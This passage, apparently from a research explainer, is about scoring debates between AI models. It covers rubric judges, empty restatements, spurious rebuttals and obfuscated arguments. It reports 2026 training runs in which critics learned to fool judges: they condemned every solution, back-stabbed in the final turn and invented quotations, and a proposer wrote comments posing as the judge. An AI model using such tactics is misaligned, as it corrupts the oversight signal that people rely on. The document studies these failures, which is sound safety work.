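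The two failures in this study correspond to two kinds of bias in a score. A judge error occurs when the judge gives credit for a criterion that the text does not meet. A design error occurs when the judge applies the criteria correctly but the criteria leave out something that matters. A better judge can reduce judge error but not design error, because even a perfect judge of a rubric has no grounds to penalize a fault that the rubric omits.

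The results fit this distinction. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, so judge error had caused much of the damage. But even in the science run with the strong judge, which came closest to parity, judges without the rubric preferred the trained model in only 37.6% of comparisons. The warning signal did not detect this remaining problem. In the strong-judge runs, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, as it should when a model is learning its rubric, even though the answers were getting worse in ways the rubric did not cover.

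The exact size of the design error is uncertain. Judges working without a rubric had instructions to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors, which favoured the base model. The researchers trained each configuration only once, and models gave the verdicts both with and without the rubric. The researchers also did not retrain the model with more criteria about what to avoid, so the missing criteria are correlated with the lower quality but not shown to cause it. HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to things to avoid, offers some indirect support for the link. Its majority verdicts with and without the rubric agreed in 58.5% of clear cases, compared with 27.8% on the study's own medical questions.

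A rubric for the free-bus debate could easily have the same flaw. Suppose it gives points for naming the claim that free fares would draw people out of cars, giving a reason that bears on it, and citing evidence. If the judge counts "studies have looked at this" as evidence, the judge has made an error that a more careful one would catch. But if a debater cites an invented survey of forty cities, even a judge who applies these criteria perfectly must give full marks, because none of them requires the evidence to be real. Developers could add a criterion for accuracy, or change the criteria during training as new faults appear, but it is much harder to foresee every way an answer can mislead than to list what a good answer should contain.

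## Restating the crux without answering it

A debater can most easily appear to engage with a crux by restating it. An empty restatement names or rephrases the crux but gives no reason that bears on it. In the free-bus debate, the No debater might write: "This debate comes down to whether free fares would draw people out of cars. My opponent believes that they would. I believe that free fares would not draw people out of cars, and I ask you to decide on that point."

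A passage that only restates the crux shows the reader what the dispute is about but gives no new reason to believe either side. Under the LMCA rubric, raters should give such critiques low scores. In one of the rubric's examples, the position is that 10% of people isn't many, and the critique is only that 10% is quite a lot. Cooper and colleagues want that critique to score low unless it explains why 10% is a lot in the context.

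### Three useful passages that look similar

Debaters also have good reasons to restate the crux. One is to represent the opponent's view fairly, as when the No debater says, "My opponent isn't claiming that every driver would switch. The claim is about the centre, where the bus is already convenient and the price may be what puts drivers off." This gives no reason for or against the claim, but the Yes debater can now confirm or correct the restatement, and the No debater can no longer win by refuting something nobody said.

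A debater can also sharpen a vague crux: "'Out of cars' could mean that people sell their cars or that they drive less. The city wants less rush-hour traffic, so let's ask how many rush-hour car trips free fares would replace." This doesn't answer the question either, but it lets both sides see what evidence would.

A debater can also concede the point: "I accept that free fares would draw some people out of cars in the centre. I still oppose them, because the city would have to cut evening buses to pay for them." The two sides then no longer need to argue about whether free fares would reduce driving in the centre.

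The table compares these passages with the empty restatement and with the No debater's original answer, which cited traffic counts from a neighbouring town. Word overlap is the number of the crux's five content words that appear in each passage. The last column estimates LMCA's product of centrality and strength, counting only attacks on the crux.

| Passage | Word overlap | Rebuttals of the crux | Centrality × strength |
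|---|---|---|---|
| Empty restatement | 5 of 5 | 1 | about 0 |
| Fair restatement | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharpening | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Concession | 5 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer with evidence | 2 of 5 | 1 | well above 0 |

Word overlap scores the empty restatement higher than the real answer. A count of rebuttals scores the two equally, because a bare denial still contradicts the opponent. The LMCA product gives the two different scores, but it scores the three useful passages at zero, the same as the empty restatement, because none of them attacks the crux.

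LMCA's rating for dead weight does slightly better. Its rubric exempts text that clarifies a critique, so the sharpening passage would not count as dead weight. But it also exempts bad arguments, and a rater could reasonably treat the bare denial as one. To tell these passages apart reliably, a scorer would have to ask what each one lets the opponent do that they couldn't do before, such as correct a misreading or look up a particular traffic figure.

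### Why word overlap rewards restatement

*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) gives an early measure of how far debaters take up their opponents' points. The measure is based on counting words, and it shows both the appeal and the weakness of that method. The data come from 108 public debates in the American series Intelligence Squared. The audience votes before and after each debate, and the side that gains more votes wins.

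For each side, the researchers found the 20 words that most distinguished its opening statements from the other side's, and called these its talking points. They then computed

opponent coverage = (uses of the opponent's talking points) / (all content words the side uttered).

In a debate about millennials' prospects, the side defending them used "volunteer" as a talking point. The other side also used the word, but to argue that young people volunteer to help their college applications or because their schools require it.

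Opponent coverage rose once the opening statements ended and the sides began to answer each other. A second measure counted words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side then used at least twice. Winners adopted more of these words than losers did. Three annotators read a sample of 50 cases and judged that the opponents had challenged the point in 26 and supported it in 7. Four were unclear, and the annotators rejected the match in the other 13, often because the word referred to different ideas in different places. Together, the word-based measures predicted the winner 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

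In debates between people, repeating an opponent's words was a rough sign of engagement, because speakers wanted to persuade an audience and repeated those words mostly when attacking the opponent's ideas. A debater rewarded for the words themselves can earn that reward without attacking the ideas.

The formula even penalizes a debater for adding a reason. Suppose a passage has 10 content words and 4 are the opponent's talking points, so coverage is 40%. The debater then adds a reason with 30 content words, 2 of them talking points. Coverage falls to 6/40, or 15%, so a debater trained on this measure would learn to leave the reason out. The simpler overlap grade in the table doesn't fall when a debater adds a reason, but it also doesn't rise once the crux's five words have appeared.

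Zhang and colleagues required two uses of a word to exclude simple echoes. That works for speakers who don't know the rule, but a debater under optimization pressure can just repeat the word.

*Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) has separate measures for echo, where a doctor begins by repeating the patient's words ("This neck stiffness..."), for staying on the topic, and for uptake of an answer. An evaluator could use such measures to find debaters with high echo and low uptake. But the definition of uptake is loose for debate, because a reply counts if it merely acknowledges what the other person said.

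### How a judge mistakes topic for answer

A model judge can read for meaning, so it should do better than a word count, but checking whether a passage is about the crux is much easier than checking whether it answers it. To check for an answer, the judge has to work out what would follow if the stated reason were true. In the rubric training that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, the judge had checked only the broad topic for 21.1% of the wrongly credited criteria. For another 16.6%, the answer made the main claim but lacked the reason or qualification that the criterion required.

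Expert readers are similarly tempted to give too much credit. Cooper and colleagues found it hard to rate vague critiques that hinted at a good objection without making it, because a rater who already knows the objection can easily read it into the text. Readers can do the same with an empty restatement of a familiar crux. Most can think of a reason why drivers might ignore free buses, and may credit the debater with it.

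A model judge makes a closely related mistake on the argument about Aunt Dahlia from LMCA. The first premise is that she believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all her beliefs are true. One critique finds an "ought" in the first premise. The experts gave it full marks for centrality but almost none for strength, and between 0.00 and 0.05 overall.

Claude Opus 4, acting as judge, gave the same critique 1.0 for centrality, 0.9 for strength, 1.0 for correctness and 0.9 overall. According to its written reasoning, the premise is "grammatically descriptive", but the content of the belief contains a hidden "ought". The model correctly identified that the critique attacks the right point but missed that the attack doesn't work. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing the model some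 rated examples first prevents some of these failures.

The successful critique attacks the same point through the second premise. For the argument to work, "all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true" has to guarantee that whenever she believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. That guarantee is a claim about what people ought to do, so the argument had an "ought" in it from the start. The experts scored this critique between 0.95 and 1.00 overall.

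The failed critique gives a reason, though a mistaken one, so it is not strictly an empty restatement. It is still relevant here because nearly all its value lay in finding the crux, and the judge scored it almost as if it had also answered the crux.

### How well models judge arguments now

Models have improved at this since 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, explains that a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the experts don't fully agree, even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

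In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported that the best models were still well below that ceiling, and loosely estimated that models would start to reach it about a year later. The top model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on their wider Conceptual Reasoning Index, which has an estimated ceiling of 91. LMCA makes up 60% of that index. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, so models released since August may be closer.

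A high LMCA score would not make a judge safe to optimize against. The score is a correlation, so a judge that rated every critique 0.2 too high would get the same score. The score also reflects average performance on ordinary critiques, while selection favors the ones the judge overrates most. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough limit, best-of-20 selection needs a correlation of about 0.999 if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, far above the 0.85 an ideal judge would reach on LMCA.

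*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, also from August 2026, shows how large these overratings can be and how much training can reduce them. The researchers had Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out its reasoning. The model's final rating was the average of the digits, weighted by the probability it gave each one. The researchers then trained the model on the experts' ratings, using a few hundred critiques at a time, and tested it on critiques about other positions.

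Before training, the model was very generous to bad critiques. The researchers looked at critiques in one test set that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

| Author of the junk critique | Number | Mean score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The gap between the two rows suggests that the judge was responding to the fluent, confident style of model-written text. But Cooper and colleagues used model judges to choose some of these critiques, and deliberately kept some that the judges wrongly rated highly. The model-written junk was therefore somewhat more likely to fool a judge than typical model-written junk.

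Training closed about half of the gap between this model and Claude Opus 4.8 in ranking critiques, mostly by improving its recognition of bad ones. Such training may therefore help with catching empty restatements. But the 0.9 threshold is lenient, since a judge could give an empty passage 0.8 and still pass.

To check whether the judge had merely learned the style of the bad critiques, the researchers had it rate paraphrased versions. Its ratings hardly changed and it kept its advantage over the untrained model, so the improvement did not come only from memorizing the original wording.

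The stability of the judge's ratings under paraphrase doesn't show that it was scoring reasons. The untrained model's ratings were also almost unaffected by paraphrase, and that model gave model-written junk an average of 0.72. A judge that rewards any passage on the right topic will give an empty restatement the same undeserved score before and after rewording. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may rely on superficial cues that survive paraphrasing.

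Translation into Mandarin changes the surface more, and the results were less clear. In two of the five test sets, the trained model did worse than the untrained one. Longer training seemed to help in the one test set where the researchers tried it, where the ranking error fell from 0.098 to 0.055 in Mandarin and from 0.111 to 0.053 in English.

One could test more directly for empty restatement by removing only the reasons from a passage and seeing whether the score falls. The researchers have not yet trained a model to write critiques that this judge rates highly, and they expect reward hacking to be a major problem when someone does.

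### Subtracting the score of a bare restatement

An obvious remedy is to credit a passage only for what it adds to a bare statement of the crux. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach to a related task, grading the explanations that models give for their answers. It starts from a "vacuous" explanation that only combines the question and the answer. When the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

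They train one model to predict the answer from the vacuous sentence alone and another to predict it from that sentence together with the real explanation. The score is

REV = log p(answer | explanation and vacuous sentence) − log p(answer | vacuous sentence).

If an explanation raises the probability of the answer from 0.5 to 0.8, its REV score is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If it leaves the probability at 0.5, it scores zero. On multiple-choice questions, REV gave low scores to vacuous explanations that two older measures scored highly. REV doesn't require the answer to be correct, which suits contested questions but also means that it can reward reasons for a wrong answer.

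The remedy depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested REV on true-or-false questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The vacuous sentence scored about zero, as intended. But "The answer is True", which also gives no reason, scored 0.147, while explanations made from human-written facts scored −0.038. The vacuous sentence can already reveal the answer, which leaves a real explanation little to add. In another experiment, restating the question scored 0.436, because REV's models are not given the question.

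The paper's own method, RORA, finds the words that reveal the answer, rewrites them to suit other answers, and trains the scoring model to ignore them. On the same true-or-false questions, the human explanations scored 0.115, compared with 0.038 for "The answer is True". RORA's scores for individual explanations also correlated more strongly than REV's with human ratings of how much each one added (0.36 compared with 0.05). RORA doesn't check whether an explanation is factually correct.

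In a debate, if every passage about free buses has the same baseline, subtracting it lowers all the scores equally, so best-of-N selection would choose the same passage as before. Suppose a judge gives the bare crux 0.50, a fluent but empty restatement 0.70, and a short honest answer 0.65. After subtracting the 0.50 baseline, the restatement still scores higher than the answer, 0.20 to 0.15.

A fixed baseline does help when the score is a sum over several passages, because it lowers the total for ten bare restatements from 5.0 to 0.

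The ranking of single passages can change only if each passage has its own baseline. An evaluator could make one by removing the passage's reasons and scoring what remains. The empty restatement has no reasons to remove, so it scores 0.70 − 0.70 = 0. If the honest answer drops to 0.45 without its reasons, it scores 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20 and wins. Blanking out words is risky because a model can sometimes guess a missing word from the grammar around it, as Jiang, Lu and colleagues found. A model would have to rewrite the passage instead, and its mistakes would become errors in the score.

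This version also gives no credit for the fair restatement, the sharpening passage or the concession, because they contain no reasons about the crux. A debater trained on the score would learn to skip them and go straight to its arguments. The No debater might then cite figures on rush-hour trips while the Yes debater cites figures on car ownership, and both would get full credit even though neither responds to the other's reasons.

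An evaluator could give separate credit for clarification, for instance when the opponent confirms that a restatement is fair. But an opponent that is trying to win has little reason to confirm it.

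## Spurious rebuttals

A debater can still earn credit for a bad reason, even if passages without reasons earn none. Suppose the No debater writes, "My opponent's figures come from a survey that the transport ministry withdrew last year, so nothing shows that drivers would switch." If the ministry never withdrew the survey, the passage is worthless, but a judge that can't check the reason will probably score it well because it addresses the crux, contradicts the opponent and gives a reason. Comparing the passage with a baseline made by removing its reason doesn't expose the problem either, because the removal would lower the score just as it would for an honest answer.

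A spurious rebuttal is a passage in which a debater attacks the opponent's claim on the crux with a false, irrelevant or unsupported objection. The invented withdrawal is easy to classify as one, but other cases are harder.

### Borderline cases

Whether a rebuttal is spurious depends on the text, not the debater's motives. If the No debater misreads a traffic table and reports in good faith that car trips rose, the rebuttal is still spurious, because it misleads a reader as much as a lie would. Motives also make little difference to training, which can reinforce an honest mistake if it wins debates.

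A debater can also draw a spurious conclusion from a true but minor objection. For example, the No debater might point out that the survey took place in March, when fewer people cycle. That is a fair reason to trust the survey slightly less, but it comes nowhere near showing that the survey is worthless as evidence. LMCA's product of centrality and strength stays low in such cases, as it did for the ticket inspectors' jobs, while a count of rebuttals gives full credit.

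Debaters can also demand impossible proof. The No debater might say, "My opponent has not proved that even one driver would switch." This is true, since nobody can prove a prediction about drivers. But the No debater could say it even if the evidence for switching were overwhelming, and the Yes debater could say the same about the claim that drivers would stay in their cars. An objection that applies equally to every claim gives no reason to doubt this one, so the objection counts as unsupported. Asking for the survey's sample size is legitimate, because the answer could strengthen or weaken the claim.

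### Objections too intricate to check

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems and one side defended a wrong answer. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the debate away from the weak parts of their case. They also made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Some rules helped with both problems. Under these rules, each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim, and an AI debater can question a saved copy of its opponent, which has no record of what followed and so can't adapt its answer to it.

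They found no rule that deals with obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, a few false steps are mixed in with many true ones, and neither debater knows which ones are false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't show the judge why.

Their formal example shows how easily a debater can build one. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks any statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. It is the second if A is true and the first if A is false, because logicians count an if-then statement as true when its condition is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which one to attack. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way with new uncertain statements, making four claims, then eight, with only one false each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024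 claims, and a judge who checks 20 of them at random has only a 2% chance of finding the false one.

This makes rebuttals hard to score, because "there is a flaw somewhere in that argument" may be the best honest objection available or a bluff. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. An honest debater applies a test which shows that the number has smaller prime factors, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a value X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can reply that some step of the honest proof must be wrong too, without naming it. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably tell which debater was honest in this case, because the proof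 is much easier to check than the claims about factors. For their physics questions, though, they could build dishonest arguments that they saw no way to distinguish from honest ones.

An intricate objection is spurious if its force depends on a false step, even when nobody can find that step. A scorer that refuses credit to any objection it can't check in the time available may also reject honest arguments, which can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two physics problems, and each had about 30 claims when less than half of it was worked out.

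### A critic that objected to everything

In 2026, two teams trained debaters with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Wells and colleagues found that the critic learned to fool the judge, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that debate helped keep the judge reliable.

Wells and colleagues used a protocol they call propose-critique-decide. A proposer writes a solution, a critic responds to it, and a judge decides whether the solution is valid. In the short version, the judge decides right after the critique. In the long version, the proposer first replies to the critique and the critic then makes a final statement. The critic gets a higher reward when the judge rejects the solution, whether or not the solution is right.

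The open model Qwen3-30B played both debaters on the harder problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition questions. The judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and another copy of Qwen3-30B in a second. Training updated only the debaters. For comparison, the researchers trained a proposer without a critic, once to persuade the judge and once with rewards based on the true answers. The published results come from a single random seed.

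The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, both versions of debate fell between the two comparison methods, as the researchers had expected. With the stronger judge, all four methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could recognize nearly all correct solutions without help.

In the long version with the weak judge, however, the judge's verdicts matched the truth much less often after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge's verdicts worsened in the same way, but more slowly and less severely.

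The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, repeatedly calling it incomplete and inadequate as a proof. This is close to the impossible demand in the free-bus debate, since a critic can call almost any solution incomplete. In the long version, the critic also learned a tactic the researchers call a back-stab, in which it began by agreeing that the solution appeared correct, then declared it wrong in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer answer.

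A small calculation shows what a judge loses when a critic objects to everything. Suppose a judge is 60% confident that a solution is right, and the critic objects to 90% of wrong solutions and 30% of right ones. After an objection, the judge's confidence should be

0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.33.

If the critic objects to every solution, an objection carries no information, so the judge's confidence should stay at 60%. A judge that keeps reacting as before will lower its confidence to 33% and reject solutions it would otherwise have accepted.

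The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected its correct work, because training compared eight attempts at the same problem and rewarded each according to how far it beat their average. If the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, correct solutions still do better than average. Harshness that affects all eight attempts equally cancels out, but if a critic attacked correct solutions more successfully than wrong ones, training would favor the wrong ones.

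Wells and colleagues blame the critic's behaviour on the protocol, which doesn't reward the critic for honesty and lets it speak last. They suggest penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, and having both sides make their final statements simultaneously so that neither has the last word. They don't know whether these changes would make the protocol robust or merely lead the critic to subtler tricks.

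Both repairs have drawbacks in a debate about free buses. If a debater can get its opponent penalized by calling an objection spurious, it has a reason to do so every time, and the judge must settle that dispute as well. Simultaneous final statements prevent a debater from gaining an unfair advantage by saving a back-stab for last, but they also leave each side's last point unanswered.

### Shorter critiques

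Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. The debating model started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

The researchers collected eight verdicts from the judge for each solution. If six favoured the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The main version of the debate had only a solution and a critique. The researchers compared it with training a proposer alone against the same judge, a simpler method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which the paper's title abbreviates as RLAIF.

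| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Proposer alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Debate, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Proposer alone, rewarded for true answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. The 2-point gain is modest, and the analysis overstates its statistical certainty by treating several attempts at one problem as independent. The difference later in training matters more. Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy fell after its peak while its reward kept rising. The proposer had learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or an approving critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before for much longer.

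This result depended on limiting the critic's word count. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that accuracy collapsed in these runs. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, enforced through the prompt and a penalty for every excess word, all prevented the collapse.

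A brief critique can still contain a real refutation. In one transcript with a 100-word limit, the proposer calculated the minimum of an expression by assuming that an equation had three positive solutions. The critic pointed out that the equation has only one real solution at the supposed minimum, so the expression can't take that value, and the judge rejected the answer. But some errors take more than 150 words to explain, and Kenton and colleagues regard this as a serious drawback of the limit.

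Even critics that wrote briefly learned to quibble over ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem allowed complex numbers. With a limit of 150 words, they began using bold type and emphatic language. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. A prompt that told the critic to put the truth before winning and to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because the reward favoured attacking solutions.

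The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question. Letting the proposer reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of the ordinary judge with a single critique. But the proposer also learned to use the last word unfairly, by answering in capitals and accusing the critic.

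### Why the two results differ

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Longest critique | 768 tokens, several hundred words | 50 to 150 words |
| Proposer's accuracy | Rose | Rose, then held |
| Reliability of the judge | Fell | Roughly steady |

In both experiments the proposer improved when it trained against a critic, but the results for the judge differed. Kenton and colleagues attribute this difference to the difficulty of the problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve and judge most of the MATH problems, and they think Wells and colleagues had to hold it back with a short limit on its reasoning. This explanation is plausible, because a critic can win honestly only when the solution contains an error. If 95% of the solutions are right, nearly every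 win has to come from a spurious objection. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, about a quarter of the solutions were wrong even when accuracy peaked, so the critic gained by looking for real errors.

The length of the critiques probably matters at least as much. When Kenton and colleagues removed the word limit, they saw the same failure as Wells and colleagues, using their own models and harder problems. Speaking order can't explain the difference by itself, since the critic spoke last in both main experiments. The judge's ability also contributes, as both teams saw worse behaviour with weaker judges. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain.

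### When critics help the judge

A critic that hasn't learned to attack everything is useful only under some conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate without training the models. A proposer solved a programming problem or a grid puzzle, a critic chose whether to agree, and a judge decided whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

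Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of debaters and judge, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the other two pairings debate made no difference. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it meets two conditions:

- The critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.
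- The judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check, instead of summarizing them as testimony.

Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. In one of the failed pairings, gpt-oss-20B judged arguments by gpt-oss-120B. The researchers read a sample of the judge's correct verdicts and found that it had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The critic's presence apparently led the judge to check less often. Because there were only five pairings, the researchers treat the two conditions as a hypothesis. Replies after the first critique changed almost no verdicts, although they might still matter in training.

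The team also compared how often judges recognized the correct verdict when the critic was right and when it was wrong:

| Debaters and judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 90.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 87.5% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 77.5% | 52.2% |

Critics make more mistakes on hard problems, where the judge would do worse anyway, and this explains some of the fall. But the largest fall occurred in a pairing that benefited from debate. The judge in that pairing had checked nearly all the solutions it judged correctly, but this is little evidence of what it does when a critic misleads it. Much of the benefit of debate seems to come from judges following a critic who is usually right.

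That makes the critic's honesty crucial. In these experiments, the critics mostly erred by failing to object to wrong solutions and seldom made up flaws. Training a critic to win can change this pattern, as it did in both 2026 training experiments. A judge that relies on the critic's good record would then keep trusting the critic after the record had changed.

### Contested questions without an answer key

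The critic's incentives would be the same in a debate about free buses. Judges would still tend to favour length and confidence, and a debater would still gain by raising a false objection when the opponent could no longer reply. But the safeguards would be weaker, because a contested question has no answer key. Wells and colleagues had the answers, so they knew their judge was rejecting correct solutions. Without them, the same change would look like a debater getting better at rebuttal, and the crux-engagement score would rise.

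People can't be relied on to notice spurious rebuttals either. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with a model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted an always-right model 67% of the time and an always-wrong model 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right model 38%. Human judges of contested questions never get such feedback, so experience alone may not teach them which debaters make false objections.

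Another difference is that Brown-Cohen and Kenton would use only the proposer's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate. They accept that the critic may lie, provided that its attacks lead to better solutions, and compare it to a defence lawyer who argues a case whether or not the client is guilty. This reasoning doesn't apply to crux engagement, because the score is meant to measure the quality of the rebuttals themselves. Training that improved opening statements but filled the rest of the debate with invented objections would fail at its purpose.

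A scorer can detect some spurious rebuttals without knowing the answer to the main question. A program can compare a quotation with the transcript, and a judge with access to documents can find out whether the ministry withdrew the survey. Such checks would have caught the invented quotations in Kenton and colleagues' weak-judge runs. They are less useful against irrelevant objections, demands for impossible proof, or true facts that a debater presents as decisive, because these require a judgment about how much an objection should change a reader's mind. We should expect a debater under pressure to shift toward errors that a scorer can't check.

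### Rewarding concessions

If debaters invent objections because they gain nothing by admitting that a point stands, an evaluator could reward them for admitting it. The Yes debater's concession about the outer routes was useful because it removed part of the dispute and came from the side that had a reason to deny the point.

*AI safety via debate* (2018), the original debate proposal, contains a precedent for the idea. Its debaters choose what to argue for and may even defend the same answer, so a debater that finds its opponent convincing need not invent a disagreement. Irving, Christiano and Amodei also suggest that when an argument combines many pieces of weak evidence, debaters could state their confidence in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the other debater had overstated it.

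Later experiments often assigned debaters their sides, which made concessions a nuisance. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) lists conceding as a frequent failure of model debaters, and its prompts for models arguing alone stress the importance of not conceding. Discouraging concessions makes sense when researchers want to see how well a judge handles the strongest case for a wrong answer. But on a contested question, both sides usually have some good points, so training debaters not to concede removes useful information.

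A concession has to earn more than a spurious rebuttal earns on average, but less than a sound one. Suppose a rebuttal earns 1 point if the judge credits it and nothing otherwise, and the judge credits 90% of sound rebuttals and 70% of spurious ones. A concession then has to earn between 0.7 and 0.9 points. If it earns less, debaters with no good answer do better by bluffing, and if it earns more, debaters do better by conceding even points they could answer well. When the judge credits both kinds of rebuttal equally often, no reward can give debaters a reason to concede only the points they can't answer well.

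A penalty for rejected rebuttals makes it easier to choose the reward for conceding. If a rejected rebuttal loses 2 points, a spurious rebuttal earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 on average and a sound one earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. Any reward between those two values would now work. But an unfamiliar sound argument that the judge accepts only 60% of the time would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the debater would learn to concede instead of making it.

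Barnes and Christiano propose a more flexible incentive, in which debaters state probabilities and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true. If the judge picks the better forecast, a debater who says 99.99% beats an honest one who says 98% whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. A logarithmic rule instead scores each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The honest debater then averages −0.10 and the overconfident one −0.18, so the honest debater does better. However, the rule requires a known outcome. If the city runs a trial, the number of car trips will eventually settle the claim. If no outcome will settle a claim, an evaluator could use the judge's final opinion instead, but that would reward the debater for predicting the judge.

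Even when no correct answer is available, one can ask whether rewarded concessions would be sincere. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models debate 50 opinion questions with no right answer and told them before each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. The models reported strong agreement with the argument they were answering in 71% to 96% of friendly replies, but in only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. A separate model that saw neither the reported agreement nor the instruction usually read the replies the same way, so the instruction had changed the text as well as the reported agreement. Yet the models ended with their initial answer in more than 90% of cases. The agreement may still have been sincere, since one can accept an argument without changing one's overall view. But if a one-line instruction can produce this much agreement, a reward for agreeing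 could too.

A debater could easily get the reward by conceding things that nobody disputes, such as that buses are useful to people without cars. The evaluator could reward only concessions on the crux, but a debater can take those back. The critic that Wells and colleagues trained learned to agree first and attack later, even without a reward for agreeing. Rewarding agreement would strengthen the incentive to do this unless a later contradiction cancelled the reward.

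The opposite danger is a debater that concedes too easily. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), groups of five GPT-4o agents answered multiple-choice questions on which they disagreed. Some answers stayed the same when an agent reconsidered alone. In 29.3% of these cases, the agent switched to another agent's answer after seeing only the others' answers, without their reasons. Some switches corrected a mistake and others introduced one. A reward for conceding would strengthen this tendency, and the judge might never hear the best reply to an objection.

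Finally, rewarding concessions gives the two debaters a common interest. Each could include a few weak claims for the other to attack and then concede them, so that one side gets credit for a rebuttal and the other for candour. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. In early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, training that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse. Elasky and his coauthors plan to test a reward that is zero when proposer and critic agree, with a penalty for both if they agree on a wrong answer. That would discourage empty agreement in mathematics or programming, but on a contested question nobody can tell when to apply the penalty.

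## Inflating the number of claims

Some debaters may add weak claims because each one raises the score. Suppose the No debater in the free-bus debate has one good argument that drivers would not switch, based on traffic counts from the neighbouring town. It could add that drivers like their privacy, that cars are warmer in winter, that people have shopping to carry and that buses get crowded, until it has ten claims. Each of these bears on the crux and may be true, so a scorer that catches empty restatements and spurious rebuttals could still credit all ten.

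Claim inflation means adding claims because the score rises with their number. A thorough debater may also make many claims, and a single transcript rarely shows why a debater included one. Inflation differs from thoroughness in how much the extra claims help the reader.

### When ten points are better than one

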